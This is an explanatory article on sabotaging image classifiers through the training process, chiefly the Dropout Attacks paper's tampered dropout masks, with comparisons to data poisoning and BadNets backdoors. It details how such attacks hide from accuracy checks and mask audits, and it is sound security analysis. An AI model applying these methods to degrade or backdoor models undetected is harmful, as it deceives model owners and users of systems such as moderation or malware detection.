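# Training-time attacks that sabotage a model without altering its data

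## How training can be sabotaged while the data stay intact

A training-process attack sabotages a machine-learning model by tampering with the computation that trains it, while leaving the stored training examples and their labels unchanged. The attacker might choose which parts of the model to switch off during training, the order in which the examples arrive, or the numbers the model starts from. Comparing the dataset with the original copy will not reveal the attack. The finished model may recognise nothing, or it may do well on everything except one kind of input.

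The models here are mainly classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and assign it to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural-network classifier computes its answer using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that give the right answer on examples whose answers people already know.

That search takes a lot of computing, so many developers hand it to a cloud service. In outsourced training, the owner uploads a training script and a dataset to machines that someone else controls, and gets back a set of weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019) describes how a cautious owner decides whether to accept them. She holds back some labelled examples, measures the returned model's accuracy on them, and accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a threshold, which might come from a service contract or from a simpler model she trained in-house.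 This test doesn't check how the provider produced the weights.

### One training step

Before the first training step, the program fills the model with random weights. These come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that computes its whole sequence from one starting value, the seed. The randomness matters because if all the neurons in a layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and stay identical. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists what an attacker could gain at each point where training relies on random numbers. One of the listed attacks is planting bad starting weights, which can lower accuracy or lengthen training and requires no knowledge of the data.

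Each step then begins with a batch, the group of examples (say 128 images) from which the program computes one update of the weights. A uniformly random draw makes the batch a fair sample of the dataset. An attacker who controls the draw can reorder the examples inside a batch or the batches themselves, and every image still appears with its correct label. Many programs also crop, flip or recolour each image at random as they load it, to add variety. An attacker who chooses these changes can influence what the model learns from an image without altering the file on disk.

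The batch then moves through the network's layers in the forward pass. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The result for one neuron and one example is an activation. An operator is one step of this computation, such as a matrix multiplication or the non-linear function.

Dropout is also an operator, but an unusual one because it deliberately discards results. During training, it sets randomly chosen neuron outputs to zero. This keeps neurons from relying too much on one another and so reduces overfitting, in which a model fits the training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. Each output is set to zero with probability r, the dropout rate. A table called the mask marks dropped outputs with 0 and kept outputs with 1, and the program multiplies the kept outputs by 1/(1 − r) to compensate. For example, if r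 = 0.5, the activations are 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1, and the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1, then the next layer receives 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.2. Averaged over many random masks, each neuron passes on its original value a, since (1 − r) × a/(1 − r) = a. The program turns dropout off after training.

An attacker can leave the training arithmetic unchanged and choose only which neurons dropout switches off. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) found that this was enough to stop a model from learning or to spoil its results for a single class.

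Why so little control goes so far becomes clear in the second half of the step. The last layer turns its sums into one probability per class, and a loss function scores the answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class: about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The backward pass then works out the gradient, which tells the program, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. With this loss, the gradient that one example contributes to the weight between neuron j and output class k is

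h_j × (p_k − y_k),

where h_j is the neuron's output after dropout, p_k is the probability the model gave to class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the mask has set h_j to zero, the whole product is zero. The example leaves no trace on that weight, and for the same reason none on the weights that feed the neuron. So whoever picks the mask decides which examples teach which neurons.

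Finally, the program averages the gradients over the batch and moves every weight a small distance against its gradient: w ← w − η × g, where g is the averaged gradient and η is the learning rate. An attacker could falsify g or change η at this step. When several machines share the work, one of them could also send its gradient late, after the others have replaced the weights it was computed from.

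### Accuracy, precision and recall

The damage an owner notices depends on what she measures. Suppose she tests a model on 300 photographs, 100 each of cats, dogs and horses.

| Sound model | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cat | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| True dog | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| True horse | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, here 240 of 300, or 80%. The precision of a class is the share of predictions of that class that are correct. The model predicted "cat" 100 times and was right 80 times, so its precision for cats is 80%. The recall of a class is the share of its true members that the model labels correctly, which for cats also happens to be 80 out of 100.

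Now take a model that someone has nudged towards answering "cat".

| Sabotaged model | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cat | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| True dog | 20 | 71 | 9 |
| True horse | 20 | 9 | 71 |

The model still gives 240 correct answers, so accuracy is still 80%. Recall for cats has risen to 98%, but the model now answers "cat" 138 times and is right only 98 times, so precision for cats has fallen to 71%. With three classes, the 40 false cats noticeably lower recall for dogs and horses. With a hundred classes, the same 40 errors would be spread over 99 other classes, an average of less than one image each, and an owner could easily attribute that to chance.

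Pushing the model the other way, so that it rarely answers "cat", would lower recall. If it never gave that answer, precision for cats would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

An availability attack lowers the accuracy of the whole model, or slows or stops its training. A class-targeted attack damages the results for one chosen class and leaves the others nearly unchanged. Which metric falls can matter a good deal to the victim. For example, if a moderation system loses precision on the class "harmless", it lets harmful pictures through but still passes the harmless ones, so nobody complains. An owner who accepts models on accuracy alone, as in the test that Gu and colleagues describe, has a fair chance of catching an availability attack but a poor chance of catching a class-targeted one.

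### Who could do it

Four kinds of attacker come up in this literature, and their access differs a lot.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Examples, labels, activations, gradients and weights | Any part of the run, including the weights it returns |
| Rogue employee of the provider | The same, as far as the employee's permissions reach | Software on the training machines, such as the dropout code |
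| Author of a software dependency | What the program passes to that component: for dropout, activations and their gradients, usually without labels | The output of that component |
| One worker among many | Its own examples and labels, its own activations and gradients, and the shared weights | The updates it sends, and when it sends them |

Access to labels makes the biggest difference to what an attacker can do. To damage the class "cat" by choosing masks, the attacker has to know which rows of the activation table belong to cats. A provider, or an employee who can read the whole pipeline, can look up the labels. An attacker who controls only the dropout function normally cannot, because dropout doesn't use labels and the program doesn't pass them in. Yuan and colleagues distinguish their attacks by whether the attacker has the labels and by the attacker's objective. Even without labels,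 an attacker can sometimes work out which activations belong to the same class, because these tend to cluster together near the end of a network. Restricting the attacker to a single component is also partly a modelling assumption, since code inside an installed package can often reach other parts of the program that loads it.

An attacker who writes a software dependency has the least access to any one victim but could reach the most victims. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install and trust. Malicious dependencies have already appeared in the ecosystem around PyTorch, a widely used training framework.

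The other machines dilute whatever a single worker sends. In federated learning, many clients train on their own data and a server combines their updates. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that attacks can lower the shared model's accuracy in this setting, but usually only when the attacker controls a large percentage of the clients.

A cloud provider that bills by the hour has a motive to slow training because it earns more when training takes longer. Yuan and colleagues also cite a startup that sued Tencent Cloud in 2019 for degrading its model's performance. An outsider might want a particular model to fail. In their example, the model is a malware detector that protects a company's computers from the attacker.

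### Why not just overwrite the model?

Gu and colleagues let their attacker, the training provider, return any weights it likes, whether by adding examples, changing the learning rate, or setting the weights by hand. A provider with this freedom does not seem to need a trick with dropout, so what advantage does the subtler method offer?

Most attackers don't have enough access to rewrite the training pipeline or replace the finished model. Someone who has compromised the laptop of the employee in charge of a company's software dependencies can swap one package for another but would need far more access to do either. In the malware example, swapping the dropout function is one step in a longer attack. It biases the detector, which gives the attacker's own malware a better chance of getting past it.

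Tampering with dropout is also harder to detect than tampering with a matrix multiplication. An owner who distrusts the provider could log and check the inputs and outputs of every operator. This would expose a tampered matrix multiplication, which has only one correct output, apart from rounding. But a dropout layer has an enormous number of acceptable outputs. The owner can check that roughly the right share of values became zero and that the rest were multiplied by 1/(1 − r), but a malicious mask passes both checks. A stricter check would require recording every mask, which Yuan and colleagues consider too resource-intensive.

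They also argue that the attack is deniable, because an ordinary dropout layer could have picked the same neurons. That is possible, but at a rate of 0.5, ordinary dropout removes a given neuron twenty times in a row only about once in a million tries, and an attack that lasts for thousands of steps would leave a pattern that chance would practically never produce. The denial would therefore fail if anyone had kept the dropout masks. At present, people probably don't normally keep them, so the attack is deniable in practice, mostly because of poor record-keeping.

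### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning can have the same goal as a class-targeted attack on the training process, but the attacker intervenes in the data instead. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao tried to make an image classifier fail on one class while sparing the rest. They altered the pixels in photographs of trucks, the victim class, to strengthen the features that the model associated with trucks and weaken those it associated with airplanes. Then they labelled the results "airplane". They also altered pictures from the other classes to strengthen each class's own features, but kept those labels correct. When they retrained an existing model on a mixture in which half the images were poisoned, its recall for trucks dropped by 51 percentage points, and no other class lost more than 5.3. Switching the labels on the truck pictures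 without changing the pixels lowered recall for trucks by only 8 points.

That attack is precise, but it leaves evidence in the dataset. An owner who has a clean copy can compare it with the training data. An owner without one can look for outliers, though Zhao and Lao consider that defence easy to evade. Neither method works against tampered masks or a tampered order of examples, because the examples themselves are genuine.

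A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose in advance, and then gives the attacker's answer. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector that mistook stop signs with a small sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, for speed-limit signs. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point, so an owner who tests only ordinary images would see almost no sign of it.

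The sabotage described above needs no trigger. It harms performance on ordinary inputs, so anyone who tests the affected class with enough examples can in principle detect it. *Dropout Attacks* opens with an imaginary data scientist who checks precision and recall on fresh data, finds them acceptable, and misses the sabotage. But the paper measures the loss of precision on an ordinary test set, so she must have accepted low scores, or the attacker must have chosen to do only modest damage.

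The two categories, tampering with the training process and planting backdoors, can overlap. Prabhu and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the order of the data, or the random crops and colour changes applied to images, can plant a backdoor without altering any files.

### Where the NIST taxonomy puts these attacks

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the standard reference for classifying attacks on machine learning. Its latest final edition dates from March 2025. NIST (2026) published a draft successor focused on attacks against agentic systems on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

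The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One of the six capabilities, "source code control", fits this subject closely because the attacker modifies the code of the learning algorithm, "such as the random number generator or any third-party libraries". A dishonest worker in federated learning falls under a separate capability, "model control", because it sends false updates to the weights.

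These attacks fit the taxonomy's categories of attacker goals less closely. "Availability breakdown" covers damage to the whole model, while "integrity violation", for poisoning, mostly means wrong answers on a small set of chosen samples or on inputs with a trigger. The loss of one entire class falls between the two. The taxonomy files the dropout attack under supply-chain model poisoning, although the attacker never touches the weights directly. (Alina Oprea is an author of both the taxonomy and *Dropout Attacks*.) Program verification might help defend against this group of attacks, but the randomness in training makes verification harder, and the taxonomy calls the design of models that withstand them a critical open problem.

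They also caution that poisoning of any kind is difficult in the real world because it requires control over training. The real cases they list are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In all three, outsiders fed bad data to a system that kept learning after its release, and nobody tampered with the training computation itself.

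## Choosing which neurons to drop so that the model or one class is never learned

Dropout should pick neurons at random. In *Dropout Attacks*, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, Yuan and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do by picking them deliberately. Their attacker controls a dropout layer and nothing else in the training pipeline. To keep the layer looking normal from outside, the attacker also has to obey two rules:

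- The layer drops the share of units that the dropout rate r prescribes.
- Every output is either zero or the input multiplied by 1/(1 − r).

At a rate of 0.5, the default in PyTorch, dropout sets half the values to zero and doubles the other half, and the attacker can only choose which values go in each half.

The attacks follow the first rule more exactly than ordinary dropout does. Ordinary dropout decides on each unit separately, so the number of zeros varies from batch to batch. With 128 examples, a layer of 512 neurons and a dropout rate of 0.5, it averages 32,768 with a standard deviation of 128. The pseudocode for the attack on the whole model drops exactly the same number every time, which would look odd to anyone who counted, though an attacker could easily add some variation. In *Verifiable Dropout*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025) check which units became zero, not just how many,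 using cryptographic proofs that take a lot of computing time.

### A crude attack that does little harm

Dropout works on a table of activations in which each row belongs to one example and each column to one neuron. Yuan and colleagues first tried what they call a toy attack, in which they set the dropout rate r to 0.5 and always dropped the top half of the rows. Half of every batch then contributed almost nothing to training. The other half passed through with no activations dropped, so the layer no longer helped prevent overfitting.

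This did surprisingly little damage. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy after 12 epochs (passes through the training data) fell from 82.8% to 79.4%.

The likely reason is shuffling. Training programs usually reorder the examples each epoch, so an image has an even chance of landing in the half that gets through. Over 12 epochs it gets through six times on average, and the chance that it never does is 1 in 4,096, which would affect about 11 of the 45,000 training images. The model still trains on almost every image, but half as often. To do serious damage, the attacker has to withhold the same kind of information every time.

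### Dropping the largest activations

The min activation attack ranks the activations of all examples in the table together and drops the largest until it has used up the quota. It needs no labels, so an attacker who controls only the dropout code could run it.

A batch of four images produces 16 activations in a layer of four neurons, and at r = 0.5 the attacker has to drop eight of them.

| Image | Activations | Passed on under min activation |
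|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0.4, 0, 0.6 |
| Cat | 0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0, 0.8, 0 |
| Ship | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| Frog | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2 |

The mask drops every activation of 0.5 or more. The original activations add up to 7.5, and random masks would pass on the same total on average, but this mask passes on only 4.0.

The attack blocks learning by setting the largest activations to zero. Each training example corrects an output weight in proportion to the activation of the neuron that feeds it, so for a given error, the largest activations would produce the largest corrections. Yuan and colleagues also believe that the most active neurons encode most of the features that distinguish one class from another.

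The attack is probably much stronger than the small example suggests because the paper's networks use ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With fresh random weights, about half the sums are negative, so about half the activations are already zero before dropout. Dropping the largest half then removes nearly every positive value, and the next layer receives almost only zeros. That layer can still adjust its biases, the constants it adds to its sums, but those carry no information about the image. The paper doesn't report how many activations were zero, so this explanation is an inference.

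### What happened in the experiments

Yuan and colleagues ran the attacks on three standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. For MNIST they used a network of four fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. For the CIFAR sets they used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The CIFAR-10 network was small, and the CIFAR-100 network was a modified VGG16.

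They trained in batches of 128, held back a tenth of the training data for validation, and measured the results on a separate test set. They attacked only the last dropout layer in each network. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Epochs | Accuracy with normal dropout | Accuracy under min activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 97.4% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 82.8% | 10.5% |
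| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60.9% | 1.0% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on the first two datasets and 1% on the third, so the attacked models had learned next to nothing. (The reviewers' summary printed with the paper speaks of reducing accuracy "by 10-12%". Accuracy fell *to* that level.)

These were short runs of fairly modest models. Yuan and colleagues chose their training settings for speed and decent accuracy, and they acknowledge that the settings may not be optimal. For comparison, a stronger network with ordinary dropout, the baseline in *MaxDropout* (Santos, Colombo and colleagues, 2020), reaches about 96% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. The attacked models probably would not have recovered with more training under the same attack, because their validation loss never fell from one epoch to the next.

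Santos and colleagues recommend a method, MaxDropout, that sounds much like the attack. They switch off the most active neurons during training, hoping to force the less active ones to learn useful features. When they replaced ordinary dropout with this method, the error rate went from 3.89% to 3.84% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.85% to 18.81% on CIFAR-100. These differences are too small to show much about whether the method helps, but the models plainly didn't collapse.

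The two methods remove different amounts. MaxDropout draws a new rate between 0 and r each time and uses it to set a threshold relative to the largest activation. If it drew 0.3 for the four-image batch above, it would remove the four values above 0.63, which is 70% of the largest activation, 0.9. The min activation attack removes eight every time. Santos and colleagues also used different networks and put the layer in other places, so these results don't show exactly which difference allows the model to learn. Still, a model can evidently learn despite losing some of its strongest activations.

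The attack's results at lower dropout rates support the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues repeated it with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, and the models quickly regained accuracy as the rate fell, though those trained on CIFAR-100 recovered only at 0.1. If half the activations are positive, a rate of 0.3 still removes three-fifths of the positive ones, but a rate of 0.1 removes only a fifth.

### Hiding one class from the model

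An attacker can use the sample dropping attack to keep a model from learning a single class. The attack drops every unit in the target class's rows, then uses the rest of the quota to drop random units in the other rows.

Suppose the target in the four-image batch is "airplane". The quota is again eight units out of 16. Blanking the airplane row uses four, which leaves four to drop among the 12 units of the cat, the ship and the frog. The attacker therefore applies ordinary dropout to those rows at a rate of 4/12, or one third. One possible result is:

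| Image | Activations | Mask | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cat | 0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.2, 0, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Ship | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| Frog | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.8, 0 |

The table has eight zeros and eight doubled values, as the two rules require. With four neurons, a randomly drawn mask would set every value in a given row to zero once in 16 tries, but with hundreds of neurons this would almost never happen.

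If the target class makes up a share f of the batch, the other rows get a dropout rate of (r − f)/(1 − f). At r = 0.5, that rate is 44% when the target class is a tenth of the batch. When it is a hundredth, the rate is 49.5%, so the other classes train almost normally.

The second rule has a small side effect. It fixes the multiplier at 2, although a rate of one third would call for only 1.5, so the surviving classes' activations are too large on average by a factor of 1/(1 − f). They are a third too large in the example, but 11% too large with ten equal classes and 1% with a hundred.

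When the dropped neurons block every airplane example, the model learns to avoid predicting "airplane" rather than just guessing when shown one, because every example that gets through counts as evidence against that class. For each of these examples, y_k is 0 for the airplane class, so the gradient on an airplane weight, h_j × (p_k − y_k), reduces to h_j × p_k. With ReLU this is never negative, so these examples can only lower the weight or leave it unchanged, and no airplane examples get through to raise it.

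The blanked rows contain only zeros, but they can still change the output layer's biases, because the attacked layer in the CIFAR-10 network feeds straight into the output layer. During training, an entirely blank row almost always comes with the label "airplane", and blankness is the only sign of an airplane that the output layer can learn. Real photographs don't produce blank rows once training ends and dropout is off, so that sign is then missing.

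The measured results fit this account. Yuan and colleagues targeted the digit zero in MNIST, airplanes in CIFAR-10 and apples in CIFAR-100, and they report similar results for all the other classes.

| Dataset and target | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked | Target recall, normal | Target recall, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zero | 97.4% | 88.0% | 98.9% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane | 82.8% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
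| CIFAR-100, apple | 60.9% | 59.7% | 80.2% | 0.0% |

Precision for the target class is undefined on the CIFAR sets because the models never predicted that class. On MNIST, the model predicted zero for at least one image in four of the five runs. Those predictions were all correct in three of the four runs and 93.3% correct in the other.

The attack barely affected recall for the other classes. Airplanes make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a fall in their recall from 84.5% to zero should lower overall accuracy by about 8.4 points, which matches the actual drop. But all 1,000 test airplanes were given other labels, so precision must have fallen for at least one of the other nine classes.

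This attack is harder to notice from accuracy alone when there are more classes. An owner might well question a loss of 8 points but would have little reason to question the 1.2 points lost on CIFAR-100. However, counting the model's predictions for each class, even on unlabelled photographs, would show that it never predicts "apple".

### When the quota is too small

Blanking whole rows is conspicuous, so an attacker might prefer to leave a few units in place. Yuan and colleagues tested this by dropping 90%, 80% or 70% of the units in each target example and lowering the drop rate for the other classes to keep the overall rate at 0.5. On MNIST, recall for zeros almost fully recovered even with 90% dropped, so a tenth of the neurons was evidently enough to learn the class. On the two CIFAR sets, recall improved but did not return to its normal level in these tests. An attacker who leaves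 some units in place therefore does much less damage, especially when the class is easy to recognise.

A batch also can't contain more target-class examples than the attacker can blank. With a batch of 128 and r = 0.5, the attacker can blank 64 rows, and a CIFAR-10 batch of that size contains about 13 airplanes. Yuan and colleagues infer that the attack would also work at lower rates, as long as the rate exceeds the target class's share of the data. If the target class is too large, or the attacker targets too many classes at once, some examples are not blanked and the model learns those classes slowly.

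This limit protects common classes much better than rare ones. If 80% of a moderation system's training pictures are harmless, an attacker with r = 0.5 could blank only five-eighths of the harmless ones. The attacker could blank all the harmful pictures without reaching the limit, and a model that never learned to recognise them would let them all through.

Low dropout rates are a bigger obstacle in language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) recount in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that dropout rates started at 0.5. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and the developers of the LLaMA models don't report using dropout at all. Liu and colleagues found that models trained for a single pass over their data do better without it. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Drop Dropout* that dropout has largely disappeared from the pretraining of large language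 models, so there is now usually no mask to tamper with.

Dropout still helps when data are scarce and the model goes through them several times, as is common in fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular task). Liu and colleagues used a rate of 0.15 when they fine-tuned models to sort pairs of sentences into three classes of roughly equal size. At that rate, an attacker could blank less than half of one class. The min activation attack would probably do little there either, judging by the image results at 0.1, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test language models.

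Elhoushi and colleagues want to bring back layer dropout, a different kind that skips whole layers of the network for randomly chosen examples. Sample dropping wouldn't carry over directly, because an example's activations pass around a skipped layer unchanged. The attacker can withhold some processing but can't blank the example.

### How practical the attacks are

Sample dropping needs labels, so Yuan and colleagues wrote a custom PyTorch dropout layer that accepts them as an additional input. They concede that their implementation takes about as much effort as modifying the training framework. They suggest that an attacker might get the same effect by corrupting only the random number generator, but leave that to future research.

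They also leave open how well the attack works on earlier layers of the network. They report that it works better close to the output, and all their results come from layers there.

Their claim that larger models and datasets are more vulnerable also needs some caution. It rests partly on the slower recovery of the CIFAR models at low dropout rates and under partial dropping. But the three experiments differ in dataset, network and length of training, and the learning rate also changes for CIFAR-100. The results therefore can't separate the effect of a bigger model from that of a harder task, and the harder task alone might explain them.

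## Lowering the precision or recall of one class through dropout

An owner can spot a model that never predicts "airplane" by counting its predictions. The neuron separation attack avoids this giveaway. The model still recognises the target class, often with higher recall than before, but it also gives that label to many images from other classes, which lowers precision. Overall accuracy barely changes. Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on the same networks and datasets as their cruder attacks. The attacker again controls only the mask in the last dropout layer and must follow the same two rules.

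### Biasing a tenth of the neurons

The attacker picks a fixed group of neurons, by default 10% of the layer, and drops these "separated neurons" for almost every example throughout training. On rare occasions, for an image from the target class, the attacker instead keeps the separated neurons and drops all the others. The rest of the layer trains on all other examples with ordinary dropout.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, the fourth is the separated one, and the target class is "airplane". Four images produce 16 activations, and at a dropout rate of 0.5 the attacker has to drop eight of them.

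| Image | Usual mask | Mask on a rare occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Ship | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Frog | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

In the usual mask, four of the eight zeros are in the fourth column, and the attacker places the other four at random. In a real layer with 10% of the neurons separated, the other neurons have a dropout rate of (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 44%, so they train almost normally.

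Suppose the airplane's fourth activation is 0.3 on one of the rare occasions when dropout keeps it, and the layer doubles it to 0.6. If the model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the gradient on the weight from this neuron to "airplane" is 0.6 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.54. The gradient on its weight to each of the other nine classes is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Weights move against their gradients, so the airplane weight rises and the other nine fall.

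An ordinary neuron would soon lose such a bias, because the next cat or ship that activated it would push the airplane weight back down. The mask drops the separated neuron for every cat and ship, so that neuron never gets this correction.

After training, dropout is off, so the separated neurons are active for all kinds of images and each adds a little to the "airplane" score. The other neurons trained without this extra amount, so nothing in their weights offsets it. They still outweigh it when the image is clearly a cat, but it can change the prediction for an ambiguous image to "airplane".

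To lower recall, an attacker reverses the procedure and gives the separated neurons a few examples from every class except the target. As under sample dropping, the weights from those neurons to "airplane" can then fall but not rise. The trained model needs stronger evidence to predict "airplane", so it misses more airplanes, but a larger share of its "airplane" predictions are correct. Recall doesn't fall to zero, because nine-tenths of the layer still trains on airplanes.

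### The two settings

The attacker can adjust what share of neurons to separate and what share of target images reach those neurons. By default, each target image has a 0.01% chance of reaching them.

CIFAR-10 has about 4,500 airplanes in its training portion, and 12 epochs present them 54,000 times, so only five or six get through. Yuan and colleagues report about six for both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The MNIST figure seems high, since fewer than three should get through in five epochs over about 5,300 zeros. On CIFAR-100, the default chance would have let through only about one apple in the whole run, and Yuan and colleagues raised the chance to 0.05%, which gives four or five.

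Letting more target images reach the separated neurons strengthens the bias but makes the attack easier to notice. As the chance of letting each image through rises from 0.01% towards 100%, precision for the target class collapses first, followed by overall accuracy. The attack is class-targeted below about 0.1% and becomes an availability attack above about 10%, though the exact limits depend on the dataset. This is partly because an airplane that reaches the separated neurons does not reach the rest of the layer, so at 100% the other neurons receive no airplanes.

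The usable range for the share of neurons is narrower. Separating 1%, 3% or 5% of the neurons had little effect. Precision fell clearly when the share was 10% or more, but separating 20% lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a normal 82.8% to below 80%. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on CIFAR-10 would therefore separate at least 10% but less than 20%. MNIST results changed much less across the same range.

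### Why ten images can be enough

Yuan and colleagues were surprised that so few examples had such an effect, so they tested the effect directly. They let ten airplane images through to the separated neurons, all within one epoch, and none in the other 11. Over the run, the model processed 540,000 images, counting repeats. When the ten came before the sixth epoch, precision for airplanes fell by about 20 percentage points, averaged over five runs. The effect was weaker in later epochs.

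The optimiser probably contributes a good deal. All the models were trained with Adam, a common refinement of the basic weight update that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. The weights leading out of a separated neuron have had gradients of exactly zero for hundreds or thousands of steps, so Adam divides their steps by a number close to zero.

With Adam's usual settings, the first non-zero gradient after a long run of zeros moves the weight by about three times the learning rate. Over the following steps, momentum brings the total to about 30 times the learning rate, almost regardless of how small the gradient was. At the CIFAR-10 learning rate of 0.001, the total is about 0.03. In a layer of 512 neurons, PyTorch by default draws the starting output weights from between −0.044 and 0.044. A single exposure could therefore move a weight by about the typical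 size of its starting value, and would do so for every active separated neuron at once. The paper doesn't try another optimiser, so this is an inference.

The paper's explanation for the weaker late effect is also doubtful. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the learning rate under Adam shrinks towards the end of training. But Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, and a separated neuron's weights have no history of large gradients to make their steps smaller. Perhaps the rest of the layer has larger weights by then, so a push of the same size changes fewer answers.

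### What the attack did to the three datasets

| Dataset and target | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Target recall, normal → attacked | Target precision, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zero | 97.4% → 97.2% | 98.9% → 99.5% | 97.9% → 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane | 82.8% → 81.3% | 84.5% → 95.0% | 84.6% → 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100, apple | 60.9% → 61.2% | 80.2% → 98.0% | 81.7% → 47.1% |

The two figures in each pair are not directly comparable, because the normal figure is an average over five runs, while the attacked figure comes from whichever of five runs lost the least overall accuracy. This selection explains how an attack could appear to improve accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the best normal run reached 61.9%, above the attacked 61.2%.

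Yuan and colleagues justify the choice on the grounds that an attacker can train several times and keep the most convenient result. That is reasonable for a cloud provider, which controls the whole job and could hold back some labelled images to compare the results. An attacker who writes a malicious software package gets only one attempt per victim and doesn't see the result.

The selection mainly makes the attack look less noticeable. It doesn't necessarily exaggerate the loss of precision, because the researchers didn't pick the run with the lowest precision. For CIFAR-10, the averaged results of the ten-airplane test show a similar loss. The researchers didn't have time to run further variants on CIFAR-100, so the paper's headline result, the fall from 81.7% to 47.1%, rests on one selected run.

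The version that lowers recall reportedly cuts it by 50% for a class in CIFAR-10 with little change in accuracy, but "little" seems to understate the change. The normal model recognises about 845 of the 1,000 test airplanes, so halving recall removes about 422 correct answers. The attacked model can offset this by correctly classifying at most the 154 or so images of other classes that the normal model mistook for airplanes. Unless the attack also improves the model in some other way, accuracy has to fall by at least 2.7 points, or by 3.5 if the 50% means percentage points.

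### Rebuilding the counts for apples

Precision for the apple class can fall by 34.6 points while overall accuracy stays the same, because only 100 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-100 test set are apples.

The normal model correctly classifies about 80 of the apples. Its precision is 81.7%, so it predicts "apple" about 98 times (80.2/0.817), and about 18 of those predictions are false. The attacked model correctly classifies 98 apples, but its precision is 47.1%, so it predicts "apple" about 208 times (98/0.471), and 110 of those predictions are false.

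The attack therefore makes the model mislabel about 92 more images as apples. At worst, the normal model would have labelled all 92 correctly. The attacked model also labels about 18 more real apples correctly, so if its other answers stay the same, accuracy falls by at most about 74 images out of 10,000, or 0.7 percentage points.

The likely loss is smaller still. The normal model gets only about 61% of the other images right, so if the 92 were typical, about 56 of them would have been correct before. Subtracting the 18 extra apples leaves 38 fewer correct images, a loss of 0.4 points. The best normal run beat the average normal run by one point, so an owner could not tell such a loss from ordinary variation between runs.

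The same calculation works for the other datasets. (MNIST has 980 zeros in its test set.)

| Dataset and target | Correct target answers, normal → attacked | False target answers, normal → attacked | Largest expected loss of accuracy | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zero | 969 → 975 | 21 → 45 | 0.2 points | −0.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, airplane | 845 → 950 | 154 → 509 | 2.5 points | −1.5 points |
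| CIFAR-100, apple | 80 → 98 | 18 → 110 | 0.7 points | +0.3 points |

The measured changes are within the limits, except for the small gain on CIFAR-100, which comes from comparing a selected run with an average. So a class that makes up 1% of the test set can lose most of its precision through errors on another 1% of the images.

Precision could be lower in use than on the test set if apples make up a smaller share of the images. The attacked model labels about 1.1% of non-apples as apples, compared with 0.2% for the normal one. If only one image in a thousand were an apple, precision would be about 8% for the attacked model and 31% for the normal one.

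### Attacking without labels

For an attacker who has no labels, Yuan and colleagues designed a blind version that groups similar activations instead.

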